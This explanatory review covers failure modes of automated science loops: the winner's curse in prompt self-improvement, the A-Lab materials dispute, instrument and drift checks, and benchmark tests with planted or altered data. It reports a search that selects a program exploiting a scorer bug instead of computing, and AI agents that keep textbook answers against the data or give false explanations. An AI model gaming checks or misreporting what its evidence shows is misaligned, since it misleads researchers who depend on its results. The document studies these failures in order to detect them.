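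In *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias*, Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2022) compared choosing the most informative measurements with choosing measurements at random, in 1,000 simulated experiments of 100 steps each. When the loop fitted a straight line to curved data, choosing the most informative measurements led to worse predictions than choosing at random. When the model could represent the curve, it led to the same accuracy with fewer measurements. The results were similar in a simulation of people choosing between gambles, where the loop assumed the wrong theory of choice. In both cases, the disadvantage relative to random measurement tended to grow with the mismatch between the model and the truth.

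When Sloman and colleagues raised the model's assumed noise from 100 to 1,000, the penalty disappeared from the curve-fitting simulations. Assuming more noise makes the model's predictions vaguer, so they are less wrong for inputs it has not sampled. But it also weakens the conclusions that can be drawn from the same data.

*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) points out that a wrong model does harm both in choosing the data and in fitting them. The paper splits the prediction error into three parts. In the x² example, where the total error is 333, even the best line would have an error of 56, and fitting the line only at the ends adds 278 (figures are rounded). The third part is an interaction between these two errors, which is zero here but can increase or reduce the total with other models.

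Tang and colleagues built a selection rule that favours informative measurements, representative ones and those likely to make the two errors offset each other. It led to better predictions than random choice or information gain alone in three simulated problems: fitting a curve, locating sound sources and tracking a drug in the blood. In the last two, however, it collected the least representative data of all the methods, so making the data representative does not fully solve the problem.

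Corrupted measurements can also lead to poor choices of experiments. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) describe a search for hidden objects where some of the data may be corrupt but the model doesn't account for this. The standard method misjudged where to explore and failed to find the objects. They propose replacing the model's usual measure of fit with one that a few bad readings distort less. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) takes a more cautious approach, choosing experiments by how well they would work in the worst case.

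### The best result looks better than it is

Suppose a loop measures 100 candidates once each. Their true values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement noise also has a standard deviation of 1. The readings have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the top reading will be about 3.5, but that candidate's expected true value is only about 1.8.

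This follows from a general formula. If s is the standard deviation of the true values and e that of the noise,

expected true value = mean + s²/(s² + e²) × (reading − mean)

With s = e, half of a candidate's apparent advantage is noise. Each measurement is unbiased, but picking the highest reading favours candidates whose noise happened to be positive, an effect statisticians call the winner's curse. The loop may also have picked the wrong candidate, since the best of the 100 has an expected true value of 2.5.

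The remedy is to measure the winner again. A fresh reading will average 1.8, the correct value. The loop should report the fresh reading alone, because averaging it with the original would give about 2.7. If the loop retests ten finalists and reports the highest of the new readings, the winner's curse returns, and the final choice needs another measurement. Each retest should preferably use a newly prepared sample, since a contaminated one could give the same high reading twice.

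Retesting doesn't have to slow the search. In *Batched Bayesian Optimization for Drug Design in Noisy Environments*, Bellamy, Abdel Rehim and colleagues (2022) identified more active compounds in the same number of experiments when they used a retesting policy.

*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (Hu and Tang, 2026) measures the curse in loops where a language model rewrites its own instructions. The loop scores each rewrite on a small set of questions and keeps it if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang compared the loop's score for the final instructions with their score on 600 questions the loop never used. The loop's score was 13 to 20 points too high when it selected rewrites using 16 questions, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256.

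The overstatement is worse when most proposals are harmful, as they were in these loops after the first rewrite. If a rewrite lowers the true score by one standard deviation of the noise, the loop accepts it only when the noise is large enough to hide the harm, which happens about 16% of the time. Rewrites accepted this way appear, on average, half a standard deviation better than the versions they replace.

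Hu and Tang found the same problem in GEPA, a published tool for improving prompts. When GEPA started from its own best program and used 16 questions for selection, its scores implied gains of 25 points on each of two tasks. The real gains were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

Scoring the first and current instructions on 64 new questions removed the average bias in the reported gain and cut its typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. This check required a tenth as much scoring as the candidates did. It was still too imprecise to confirm a gain of a few points, which would take a few hundred questions.

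However, stricter rules for accepting rewrites did not improve the final instructions. One rule picked the best rewrite on half of the questions and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. The final instructions under this rule scored 1.6 points lower than those under the rule of keeping any rewrite that scored better, a difference that could be due to chance. This does not contradict the result of Bellamy and colleagues, because the stricter rule reused the same questions in every round instead of collecting new measurements.

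### Searching for surprise

Some loops look for surprising results instead of maximising a property. *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) explores a dataset without a research question and looks for results that change a language model's beliefs. It defines a belief by asking the model many times whether a hypothesis is true, then runs an analysis, shows the model the result and asks again. Bayesian surprise is the distance (Kullback–Leibler divergence) between the probability distributions before and after the result. The system counts a surprise only if the average belief crosses 50%. For example, if the model answers "true" 24 times out of 30 before the analysis, its belief is 78%. If it answers "true" only three times out of 30 afterwards, the combined belief is 45%, and the result counts as a surprise.

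The system arranges its hypotheses in a tree, in which each new hypothesis builds on earlier results. To decide where to look next, it compares the branches and follows the one with the highest value of

surprises per visit + C × √(2 ln(visits to the parent) / visits to the branch)

The first term favours branches that have produced surprises, the second favours neglected ones, and C sets the balance between them. Across 21 datasets, with 500 hypotheses for each, *AutoDiscovery* produced 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods. About two-thirds of its surprises also surprised human judges with advanced science degrees.

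Rewarding a system for surprising results also rewards some errors, because when a faulty analysis contradicts a true belief, the system counts the result as a discovery and explores that branch further. Faulty code was probably not a large source of false surprises, since annotators judged that 98% of the analyses in a sample from one dataset carried out the planned test correctly. But that check would not reveal errors in the dataset itself.

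The original system also left out earlier results when it asked for the model's belief about each hypothesis, so several versions of one finding could each count as a surprise. In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026) instead showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its belief. This removed 53.5% of the original surprises but added new ones equal to 16% of the original number, a net fall of about 37%. Human experts judged the problem to be smaller, with earlier findings largely implying 30% of the surprises in neuroscience and 25% of those in social science.

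Rewarding the search with the updated beliefs barely changed the number of real surprises it found, so Agarwal and colleagues had to change which hypotheses the system tested. The new version skips a hypothesis if earlier results have moved the model's belief in it by more than 0.2. It also removes near-duplicates and prioritizes hypotheses unlike those it has tested. Together these changes produced 31% more surprises under the updated beliefs. The count still depends on a language model's beliefs, so the increase does not show that more of the findings were true.

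Skipping hypotheses could also leave an early mistake uncorrected. If a false finding leads the model to predict certain further results, the system may skip the tests that would have contradicted those predictions and exposed the error. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that their method may suppress hypotheses worth revisiting. An operator could reduce this risk by testing a random sample of the skipped hypotheses.

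### A reserve of random experiments

Random experiments can also reach regions that the model has wrongly dismissed. Sloman and colleagues recommend adding exploratory trials to an adaptive search. If a missed region makes up a share p of the space, n random runs will reach it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Share of the space missed | Chance with 10 runs | Chance with 60 runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
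| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 89% | Over 99.9% | 14 |
| 5% | 40% | 95% | 59 |
| 1% | 10% | 45% | 299 |

A loop that picks experiments at random in one round out of ten will have run about 60 random experiments out of 600. That is enough to find a region covering 5% of the space, but probably not one covering 1%.

The number of random runs needed to find a missed region rises steeply with the number of variables. If the region covers a fifth of the range of each of four variables, it makes up only 0.16% of the space, and a 95% chance of reaching it takes 1,871 random runs. The nanotube search, which also had four variables, used about 100 experiments. With a single variable, evenly spaced runs do better than random ones. Twenty of them are certain to hit any unbroken stretch that covers 5% of the range.

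In *Against theory-motivated experimentation in science*, Dubova, Moskvichev and Zollman simulated scientists who chose experiments, built theories from the data and learned from one another. Those who chose experiments at random developed the most accurate theories. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *reassessing the scientific method*, they did better than scientists who tried to confirm a theory, refute one or settle a disagreement between two theories.

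Other evidence favours choosing experiments carefully. Kabra and colleagues' system needed fewer experiments than its competitors because it tested where its candidate laws disagreed. In *Do Language Models Provide Useful Priors for Autonomous Scientific Search?*, a standard optimiser did much better than a language model, which did better than random search. But the test problem in that paper was a smooth, bowl-shaped function with a single optimum, so a search that followed the early results could not settle on the wrong optimum.

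Simulations by Sloman and colleagues suggest how to reconcile these findings. Choosing experiments carefully worked better than choosing them at random when the model could represent the truth, but worse when it could not. An operator rarely knows which case applies, so it makes sense to choose most experiments carefully and some at random.

The random runs also test the model. If the loop records its prediction before each one, the average error on these runs is an unbiased estimate of the model's error over the whole space, with no need to weight the runs. The operator can compare this with the error on the runs that the loop chose. In the two-peak example, the error on the chosen runs would be only measurement noise, while the prediction for a random run at 700 °C would be off by 80 percentage points. The operator should decide in advance how large an error requires a new model, because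 otherwise the software may discard that run as an outlier.

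## Checking the instruments and the software that reads them

Random experiments can reveal that a model is wrong only if the AI system interprets their results correctly. A badly calibrated instrument or a faulty analysis program can make a failed prediction look like a success, and the system will then plan its next experiments around that false result. The best-documented dispute over such an error concerns the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, where robots make inorganic powders and software identifies them.

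### Identifying a powder with X-rays

The atoms in a crystal form evenly spaced layers. X-rays scatter strongly from these layers only at angles where the waves from successive layers reinforce one another. Bragg's law gives the angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the beam and the layers. In powder X-ray diffraction, a detector records how much radiation arrives at each value of 2θ, the angle through which the beam turns. This produces a row of peaks whose positions depend on the distances between layers and whose heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. With the copper X-rays that most laboratories use (λ = 1.54 ångströms, where an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), layers 4.20 ångströms apart give a peak at 2θ = 21.1°.

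A powder often contains several kinds of crystal, called phases, whose peaks overlap. Rietveld refinement separates them by fitting. The analyst chooses the phases that might be present, and a program calculates the pattern they would produce. It then adjusts the dimensions of each crystal, the amount of each phase and the widths of the peaks to bring the calculated pattern as close as possible to the measured one. The usual measure of misfit is

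R_wp = √[Σ w (measured − calculated)² / Σ w (measured)²]

where the sums run over all the angles and w gives less weight to noisier readings.

The program can adjust only the phases in the model. A low R_wp means those phases could have produced the pattern, but others might fit just as well.

### Forty-one compounds in 17 days

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab made 41 new compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, a success rate of 71%. The targets came from the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures. For 52 of the targets, the team knew of no earlier report of synthesis.

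For each target, models trained on published recipes proposed up to five ways to make it. Robots mixed the ingredients, heated them for four hours, ground the product and scanned it with X-rays for eight minutes. A neural network identified the phases, and a second program carried out the refinement. If the target made up less than half of the product, an active-learning algorithm proposed further recipes.

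The refinement program had learned by trial and error, with a reward for lowering R_wp. According to the supplement to the paper by Szymanski and colleagues, it trained on eight patterns from samples of a single compound. The team tested it on three mixtures of two known powders, and it recovered roughly the right proportions. These tests had known answers, but they were easy compared with the A-Lab's targets, which included 33 elements and about 40 types of crystal structure.

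### The critique

Within days of publication, the chemist Robert Palgrave of University College London objected that many of the fits were poor. Palgrave then worked with Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton on a full critique. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined 43 products, including two that A-Lab staff had finished by hand. They set aside seven in which the target made up less than half of the sample, and counted four kinds of error in the other 36:

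| Error | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
| --- | --- |
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The refinement used a different structure from the predicted one | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered as predicted, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
| The compound is the predicted one, but somebody had already reported it | 3 |

Some compounds had several errors, and only one had none. Leeman and colleagues accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its predicted compounds. All three were already known, so they concluded that it had discovered no new materials.

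The most common error concerns atomic disorder. In the predicted crystal of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate positions in a repeating cube. In a disordered crystal they share the same positions at random, as they do in mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for decades. In the ordered crystal, layers containing nickel alternate with layers that have none, which produces a peak at 21.1° in the X-ray pattern. In the disordered crystal all the layers have the same average composition, so the X-rays that would form this peak cancel out.

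The A-Lab's pattern had no peak there. The repeating cube was 4.203 ångströms wide, the width expected for a random mixture with three magnesium atoms for every nickel atom. So the sample seems to have contained the right elements in the right proportions, but in the known arrangement instead of the predicted one.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. The Materials Project lists only ordered crystals, because standard quantum calculations cannot easily represent a position that is three-quarters magnesium and one-quarter nickel. That database supplied both the targets and the patterns used to recognise them, so the assumption of perfect order affected the hypothesis and its test.

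Some of the scans could not have refuted the prediction. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the main difference between the ordered and disordered patterns is a peak at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans started at 10°. In another compound, the predicted order involved tin and antimony, which have 50 and 51 electrons. X-rays scatter from electrons, so swapping these two elements barely changes the pattern.

Leeman and colleagues also charged the A-Lab with positive testing, because it looked for evidence of the target without properly testing whether known materials explained the pattern. The neural network could have identified a different material, though, because it had learned the patterns of many known crystals that shared elements with the target. But the A-Lab had no earlier experimental reports of the targets, and if the training data also lacked the known disordered versions, the network could not have identified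 the most likely alternative.

### Two readings of one sample

Two groups read the pattern from the Ba₂ZrSnO₆ sample very differently. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which zirconium and tin atoms occupy separate positions. The A-Lab reported making this crystal, but the structure file for its fit had the two elements mixed at random, and the fit did not explain several clear peaks.

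Leeman and colleagues fitted the pattern with four known substances. Their model contained 44% BaSnO₃ and 21% BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ by weight, and the rest was tin oxide and zirconium oxide, two of the starting materials. It accounted for all the obvious peaks. BaSn₀.₅Zr₀.₅O₃ has the same elements in the same proportions as the target, but its zirconium and tin are disordered. A 1996 paper had described it.

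On this reading, the robots made a known material, and too little of it to pass the A-Lab's 50% threshold. But Szymanski and colleagues count a disordered version of a target as a success. By that standard, the critics' fit is evidence that the robots made some of the target. The exact percentages are uncertain, because Leeman and colleagues had to reconstruct the measurements from published graphs, and they do not claim their fits are definitive.

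### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the A-Lab, replied in December 2023. According to Chemistry World (2024), Ceder had "no doubt" that a person could do a better refinement, but said the aim had been to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science* reports that Ceder also offered new evidence that the samples contained the right ingredients. Such evidence has to come from individual grains, because the robots had weighed those elements into the crucible and the average composition of a whole sample would look right even if nothing had reacted.

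*Nature* published a correction in January 2026. In the *Author Correction*, Szymanski and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the training data had included it by mistake. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand and upheld 36 of the other 40 reported successes. The remaining four were inconclusive, because known phases could produce similar patterns. Reviewers checked this re-analysis. The paper, now titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, reports 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. (These are not the same 36 compounds as in the critique's table.)

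The re-analysis is good evidence that the software usually recognised the target's composition and basic structure. In each of the 36 cases, the team could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target. But the team did the re-analysis itself and used the same X-ray scans, which often cannot show whether the atoms are ordered. The team also found that one in ten reported successes no longer counted as successes after a comparison with known phases. The loop could have made that comparison before reporting them.

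The claim that the materials were new held up much less well. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or a closely related composition for 44 of the 57 targets. The A-Lab made or may have made 38 of those 44, including the two that staff finished by hand. It made or may have made four of the 13 targets without an earlier report, and Leeman and colleagues had disputed the original evidence for all four. The A-Lab's record is therefore much stronger for remaking known kinds of material than for discovering new ones.

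Much of the dispute is about which hypothesis the experiments were testing. The evidence in most cases supports the claim that the robots can make a material with a given composition and basic structure, but it usually doesn't show that they made a previously unknown, ordered crystal. The methods section of the 2023 paper allowed disordered versions when the first fit was poor, but the title and abstract claimed novel materials. An operator can avoid this confusion by writing down before the run exactly what would count as a success, including whether a disordered version would.

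### Blanks, reference samples and drift charts

A blank is a run of the whole procedure without the substance of interest. Any signal it gives must come from contamination, the container or the instrument. In X-ray diffraction, for example, scanning an empty holder shows which peaks come from the holder.

A reference sample has a known composition or value. Standards institutes sell certified ones, including a silicon powder whose strongest peak should appear at 28.44° with copper X-rays. If it appears at 28.54°, the instrument or the sample is out of position, and the peaks of other samples are probably shifted too. A robot that dispenses the wrong volume, which is King's example, can be caught with water and a balance. If the robot is set to dispense 100 microlitres of water and the water weighs 95 milligrams instead of about 100, it is dispensing about 5% too little.

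These checks might well have found nothing wrong at the A-Lab, where the dispute was over how to interpret the patterns. A more useful check would have been to use a known disordered crystal as the reference and see whether the software identified it when its target was the ordered version. A reference sample tests only the steps it passes through, so its data should go through the analysis software too.

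A drift chart plots repeated measurements of the same reference sample over time. The operator first measures it, say, 20 times while the instrument is working well, to find the average and the standard deviation, σ. The usual alarm limits are 3σ above and below the average, which give about one false alarm in 370 readings. These limits catch large faults quickly but small ones slowly:

| Sudden shift in the instrument | Average number of reference readings before an alarm |
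| --- | --- |
| 3σ | 2 |
| 2σ | 6 |
| 1σ | 44 |

A cumulative-sum chart detects small shifts sooner. It keeps a running total of how far each reading lies to one side of the average, minus half a σ, and resets to zero whenever the total would become negative. If the alarm sounds when the total passes 5σ, a shift of 1σ takes about ten readings to detect, with even fewer false alarms. But a drift chart shows only changes since the first readings, so detecting an error that was present from the start requires a certified reference.

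When a check fails, every result since the last good check is in doubt. At the A-Lab's original pace of about 21 experiments a day, a weekly check could leave almost 150 results to repeat. The laboratory now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* A loop should schedule reference samples by the number of experiments it has run rather than by date, and record those samples with the results. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* also recommends that laboratories report their noise and drift as standard.

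### Faults with and without an error message

Self-driving laboratories are fairly good at detecting faults that stop the machinery. When a rack jams overnight at the A-Lab, the system alerts a graduate student, who can check the cameras remotely. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, these faults occurred at an average rate of 3.9%, and 89% were mechanical. That rate doesn't include misidentified compounds, because a wrong identification doesn't produce an error message.

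*Experiment-as-Code Labs* (2026) calls these two classes explicit and implicit failures. An incubator with a drifted carbon dioxide sensor is an example of an implicit failure, since it may display the correct level while the cells inside grow at a different one. An explicit failure soon blocks the next run, but an implicit one can affect many runs before anyone notices.

The loop also has to record why a run failed. *AI for Science in Space* distinguishes a valid experiment that did not produce the desired material from an unreliable measurement and from an equipment breakdown. If the software gives all three a low score, the optimiser may learn to avoid a good recipe because a robot dropped the sample. Attributing every unwanted result to the equipment, however, discards evidence against the hypothesis. A loop can avoid both mistakes by using blanks, reference samples and machine records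 to decide whether a run is valid before checking whether it produced the desired result.

*La Agente Óptima* (2026) describes a safeguard against repeated breakdowns. After an unexpected fault, the software restarts the experiments automatically unless the fault is certain to recur, as with an impossible recipe. If the same fault happens twice in a row, the software waits for a person. It recognises a repeat by the type of error and the device, and ignores the wording of the error message because that includes times and volumes that change on every run.

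Detecting silent faults requires extra sensors. *AEGIS* reports detection rates for a camera-based monitor on a low-cost pipetting robot, based on five trials of each planted fault. The monitor caught a missing pipette tip every time. It caught a partial dispense in three of five trials with red dye, three of five with yellow and none of five with water, which is hard to see from the front.

The monitor normally uses a vision-language model to interpret images only in doubtful cases. When the researchers ran the model on every case, it caught all ten partial dispenses of dye but only one of the five with water, and the projected cost rose from $1.63 to $10.33 per plate of samples. Five trials are also too few to establish reliability, since a monitor that catches only 55% of faults would catch five in a row about one time in 20. For clear liquids, weighing the plate would be a better check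 than a camera.

*AEGIS* also checks the robot's instructions before a run, using a language model and 22 rules. One rule requires a fresh tip between a DNA sample and the blank, because a used tip would contaminate the blank. The researchers tested this check on 24 sets of instructions, including 11 they took from the manufacturer's tutorials and library as correct examples. Two of those 11 turned out to reuse a tip when they needed a fresh one. After the researchers relabelled these two as faulty, the system scored 0.97 out of 1 on a measure that combines the share of faults it caught with the share of its alarms that were right. This score covers only violations of the 22 rules, so it does not indicate how well the system would catch mistakes the rules don't cover.

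Unfamiliar faults are difficult partly because examples are scarce. *LabRobFail* (2026) notes that developers train laboratory agents mostly on successful runs, and offers a simulator and a dataset of failures for testing the agents. *AEGIS* partly avoids this problem because its camera monitor learns what normal runs look like and flags departures from them.

### Known alternatives and a second kind of measurement

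The A-Lab dispute suggests that the software should first try to explain the measurements with starting materials, likely contaminants and known products, including disordered ones. It should add the new material only if something remains unexplained, and then check that the improvement comes from features the known materials cannot produce. A lower R_wp is not enough, because a less symmetrical crystal has more adjustable parameters and so tends to fit better anyway. A missing peak may also raise R_wp no more than a slightly wrong peak shape does, even if that peak would be the only evidence for the predicted atomic ordering.

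*Dara* (2025) automates much of this comparison for X-ray patterns. The program searches all plausible combinations of phases for a given set of elements and refines the promising ones. If several explanations fit, it reports them all, so that an expert or another measurement can determine which is correct. It can still miss the right answer if the database lacks that crystal.

Language-model agents cannot yet do the whole task. *AutoXRD* (Wu, 2026) tested them on 100 questions about X-ray analysis and 34 complete analyses. They did best at assessing a refinement's history and deciding whether to accept the result. They were much weaker at choosing the next step, measuring the amount of each phase and carrying out the refinement. Such an agent may therefore be more useful for questioning a fit than for producing one, if it is given the alternatives.

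When two explanations predict the same X-ray pattern, the loop needs a different kind of measurement. Neutrons scatter from atomic nuclei instead of electrons, so they can often distinguish elements that scatter X-rays similarly. Elemental analysis of single grains can show whether the elements have combined or remain in separate powders. Single-crystal X-ray diffraction gives more reliable structures than powder diffraction, but it requires growing a suitable crystal first.

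After every attempt to make CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, the A-Lab team suspected that a phosphate ingredient was evaporating in the furnace. They checked with a second method, elemental analysis, which found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom instead of the 0.66 expected from the recipe. The same kind of check would have been just as useful on the reported successes, because investigating only the failures leaves false successes undetected.

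### When the scoring program is wrong

In automated program search, the measuring instrument is a program. The system writes many candidate programs, a scoring program runs each one, and the system modifies the best to produce the next batch. Suppose the aim is to multiply large tables of numbers faster. The scoring program runs a trusted but slow method, runs the candidate and compares the two answers. Because of a bug, it leaves the trusted answer in memory. A candidate that copies this answer does no multiplication, passes the comparison and finishes almost instantly. The search ranks it first and builds the next batch from it.

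A search can select an exploit even if very few candidates use it. If one candidate in 10,000 uses the leftover answer, someone testing a few dozen programs by hand will probably miss it. A search that tries 20,000 candidates has an 86% chance of producing at least one, and that one will get the best score. Rerunning the scoring program does not help, because the error is systematic. The A-Lab's refinement program posed a related risk because its reward depended on how closely the patterns matched, not on whether the model contained the right crystals.

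Before the search begins, the operator should test the scoring program on candidates whose correct scores are obvious. These could include a correct but slow program, one that returns nothing, one that always returns the same answer and one with a small deliberate mistake. The operator can also set a physical limit, such as the time the hardware needs just to read the input, and stop the search if any candidate beats it.

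The winning program then needs another test on new inputs, using a scoring program that somebody else wrote and that leaves no answers in memory. Somebody should also read the winning program's code, since a line that copies an answer instead of calculating it may be easy to spot.

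## Planting known answers to see whether conclusions follow the data

A loop can reach a correct conclusion without relying on its data. The language model in an AI scientist was trained on much of the published literature, so it may reproduce a published answer regardless of the results of its analysis. Such a loop would do well on familiar questions but badly on new ones. Ordinary reference samples cannot expose this problem because they test the measurement, not the reasoning that follows it.

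A tester can check the reasoning by giving the loop data whose correct interpretation only the tester knows. The tester then changes the data and sees whether the conclusion changes too.

### One question, four sets of data

In *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, Zhang and Li ran this test on AI agents that analyse biological data. Most of the questions are about single-cell data, which record each gene's activity in individual cells. One asks which of four genes identifies endothelial cells (the cells that line blood vessels) in human tendon. The textbook answer is PECAM1.

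Before running any agents, Zhang and Li chose a reference statistic, a calculation that shows which answer the data support. Here it is a gene's average activity in endothelial cells minus its average activity in all other cells, and the gene with the largest difference wins. They then edited the data in three ways and recalculated the statistic each time to confirm that the edit had worked. Five models produced 16 runs on each version:

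| Version | Edit | Answer the data support | Answers in 16 runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | None | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Intact | Cells and genes reordered, cells and donors renamed | PECAM1 | 16 PECAM1 |
| Withdrawn | PECAM1 deleted | None | 16 PECAM1, three with a warning that the data could not decide |
| Reversed | Values of PECAM1 and PAX7 swapped | PAX7 | 5 PAX7, 11 PECAM1 |

With the withdrawn data, an agent running on Claude Opus 5.5 noted that "PECAM1 is not in the dataset's gene list" and then chose PECAM1 as "the only option left". The benchmark compares every answer with the original key, so it gave full marks to this answer and to the 11 runs that ignored the reversed data, and no marks to the five runs that followed the reversed data.

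Evidence-grounded accuracy is the share of cases in which an agent does all of the following:

1. It gives the correct answer on the original data.
2. It changes its answer on the withdrawn data, or reports that those data cannot settle the question.
3. It gives the newly supported answer on the reversed data.

On the PECAM1 question, ordinary accuracy was 100% and evidence-grounded accuracy was 19% (3 of 16 runs). Two other runs followed the reversal but failed the second condition. They could still have reached PECAM1 by elimination, because the other three genes are well-known markers of other cells.

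### Why one run cannot settle the question

Zhang and Li also prove that no evaluation of a single run on the original data can establish whether the answer came from the data. For any run that ends in the correct answer, there could be two agents that would open the same files, execute the same code and write the same report. If the data had supported another answer, the first agent would have switched to it, while the second would have kept the original one. Only the first agent's answer depends on the data, but an evaluator that sees only the original run must give both agents the same score because their runs are identical.

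The proof applies even if the evaluator reads the complete trace log, unless the log shows that the agent never opened the data, in which case the answer cannot have come from them. If the agent runs a sensible analysis and reports the expected result, the evaluator can find out whether its conclusion depended on the data only by running it again on changed data.

### Right answers that ignore the evidence

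The full test used 18 single-cell questions. Zhang and Li started from a benchmark of 193, found 22 that a single statistic could decide, and dropped four because the data did not support the official answer. Agents running on three Claude models answered 95% of the questions correctly with the data and 83% without it. Their evidence-grounded accuracy was 41%.

When the evidence was missing, only 35% of the runs reported that the data were insufficient to decide, and 84% of those runs still gave the original answer. When the evidence supported a different answer, 61% of the runs gave that answer. Chance variation does not explain these failures, because answers on the original and intact versions agreed 98% of the time, as often as answers from two runs on identical data.

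The grounded measure also changed the ranking of the models. Claude Sonnet 5 answered every question correctly but had an evidence-grounded accuracy of 31%, while Haiku 4.5, which answered 87% correctly, reached 56%. Part of Haiku's lead came from changing its answer when data were withdrawn without reporting that they were missing. Under a stricter rule that requires such a report, every model scored between 17% and 28%.

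To test whether prior knowledge was overriding the data, Zhang and Li replaced the gene names in ten questions with meaningless identifiers. Accuracy without data fell from 87% to 27%, close to guessing, while accuracy with data barely changed (94% to 91%). The share of runs that followed reversed evidence rose from 58% to 93%. The agents could therefore analyse the reversed data, but they often reached a different conclusion when the gene names were familiar.

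A scientist might defend some of the agents that kept the textbook answer. In one reversed dataset, the gene for the light-sensitive protein of the eye's rod cells appeared to be most active in cone cells. Sonnet 5 answered "rods", concluding that somebody had mislabelled the gene. It was right to suspect the file, since Zhang and Li had moved the values. However, most runs that kept the original answer didn't mention that the data conflicted with it. Agents also followed only 67% of reversals that looked biologically ordinary, such as a change in the proportions of cell types. A loop may have good reason to distrust a measurement, but it should report what the data show and why it distrusts them.

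Yang (2026), in *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, instead kept the numbers fixed and changed the story around them. In medicine, election forensics and geopolitical forecasting, agents were more likely to confirm a claim they already considered likely. Some also searched more extensively or chose a different analysis when the story changed.

Prior knowledge was less of a problem in four synthetic genetics problems, whose answers the agents could not have read. The agents' main weakness there was imprecision. In one problem, Zhang and Li swapped the patient and control data, which changed the true value from 2.40 to −2.40. Opus 5.5's estimate changed from 1.87 to −1.87. It followed the evidence perfectly, but the benchmark gave it zero both times because the estimates were too far from the true values. Testers should therefore record separately whether an answer is accurate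 and whether it changes with the data.

Two changes to the single-cell test reduced the credit for ignoring evidence. The first was adding the option "the provided data are insufficient", which cut the credit for the original answer from 77% to 31% when the data were withdrawn, with no loss of accuracy on the original data. It helped much less with reversed data, which contained enough evidence for an answer. The second was telling an AI judge to grade whether the analysis supported the answer, rather than only whether the answer matched the key. The judge then scored a run that followed the reversal above one that did not in about 83% of comparisons, up from 12%.

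### A correct result with a false explanation

An agent can reach a correct result from the data and still explain it wrongly. Eulig (2026), in *Position*, calls this failure "Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism" and looks for it in 28 runs of a particle-physics simulation. The simulation sends a muon or an electron through ice past a light detector, and the agent must work out whether the light's arrival times can distinguish the two particles. One good measure is the share of photons that arrive within a nanosecond of the first, which at 10 metres averages 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

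None of the five Claude Opus 4.6 agents that worked without hints chose this measure. Three of them used the fraction of photons that arrived in the first 20–25% of each event's total duration. At 10 metres, this fraction was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents wrongly attributed the difference to electrons producing a sharper burst of early light. It arises because electron events contain about eight times as many photons, including a few late ones that stretch the total duration, so most of the light falls in the first quarter. The difference disappeared at 25 metres, where both particles produce few photons.

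In another five runs, Eulig planted a false claim in the background material, that electrons have the larger share of early light. All five agents rejected it after looking at the data. A few steps later, one of them recommended the spread of arrival times as the best measure and claimed that muons have an intrinsic spread of 10–15 nanoseconds. This contradicted its own results at 10 metres, which were 6.73 nanoseconds for muons and 6.52 for electrons.

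In all, Eulig found the failure in four of 20 runs with Claude and three of eight with Gemini 2.5 models. These runs show that the failure occurs, but they are weak evidence of how often it occurs now, because there were few of them, one person classified them, and newer models have surpassed those tested.

Eulig proposes testing the explanation by using it to predict results under conditions that the agent did not use to support it. If geometry really gave muons the wider spread, they should have it at every distance, which one more simulation can check. This method flagged four of the seven cases, and recalculating the known good measure flagged the other three. Eulig designed both checks after classifying the runs, so they still need testing on new cases. A false explanation can also pass the first check if its prediction happens to be correct at the chosen setting.

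### Secret signals in gravitational-wave searches

Physicists have used planted evidence to test whole research collaborations. The LIGO detectors in the United States and the Virgo detector in Italy look for gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space from events such as the merger of two black holes. During their 2009–2010 run, a few members were allowed to move the detectors' mirrors to imitate a wave. *All-sky search for gravitational-wave bursts in the first joint LIGO-GEO-Virgo run* (2010) explains that in an earlier round, the analysts did not know how many signals to expect, if any.

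On 16 September 2010, LIGO analysts saw a strong signal that their colleagues had secretly planted. *Search for Gravitational Waves from Low Mass Compact Binary Coalescence* (2011) reports that noise would produce such an event less than once in 7,000 years, and that the analysts found no fault in the instruments that could explain it. They wrote a paper announcing a discovery and voted unanimously that the evidence was sufficient. According to LIGO, they learned that the signal was planted when they opened a sealed envelope in March 2011.

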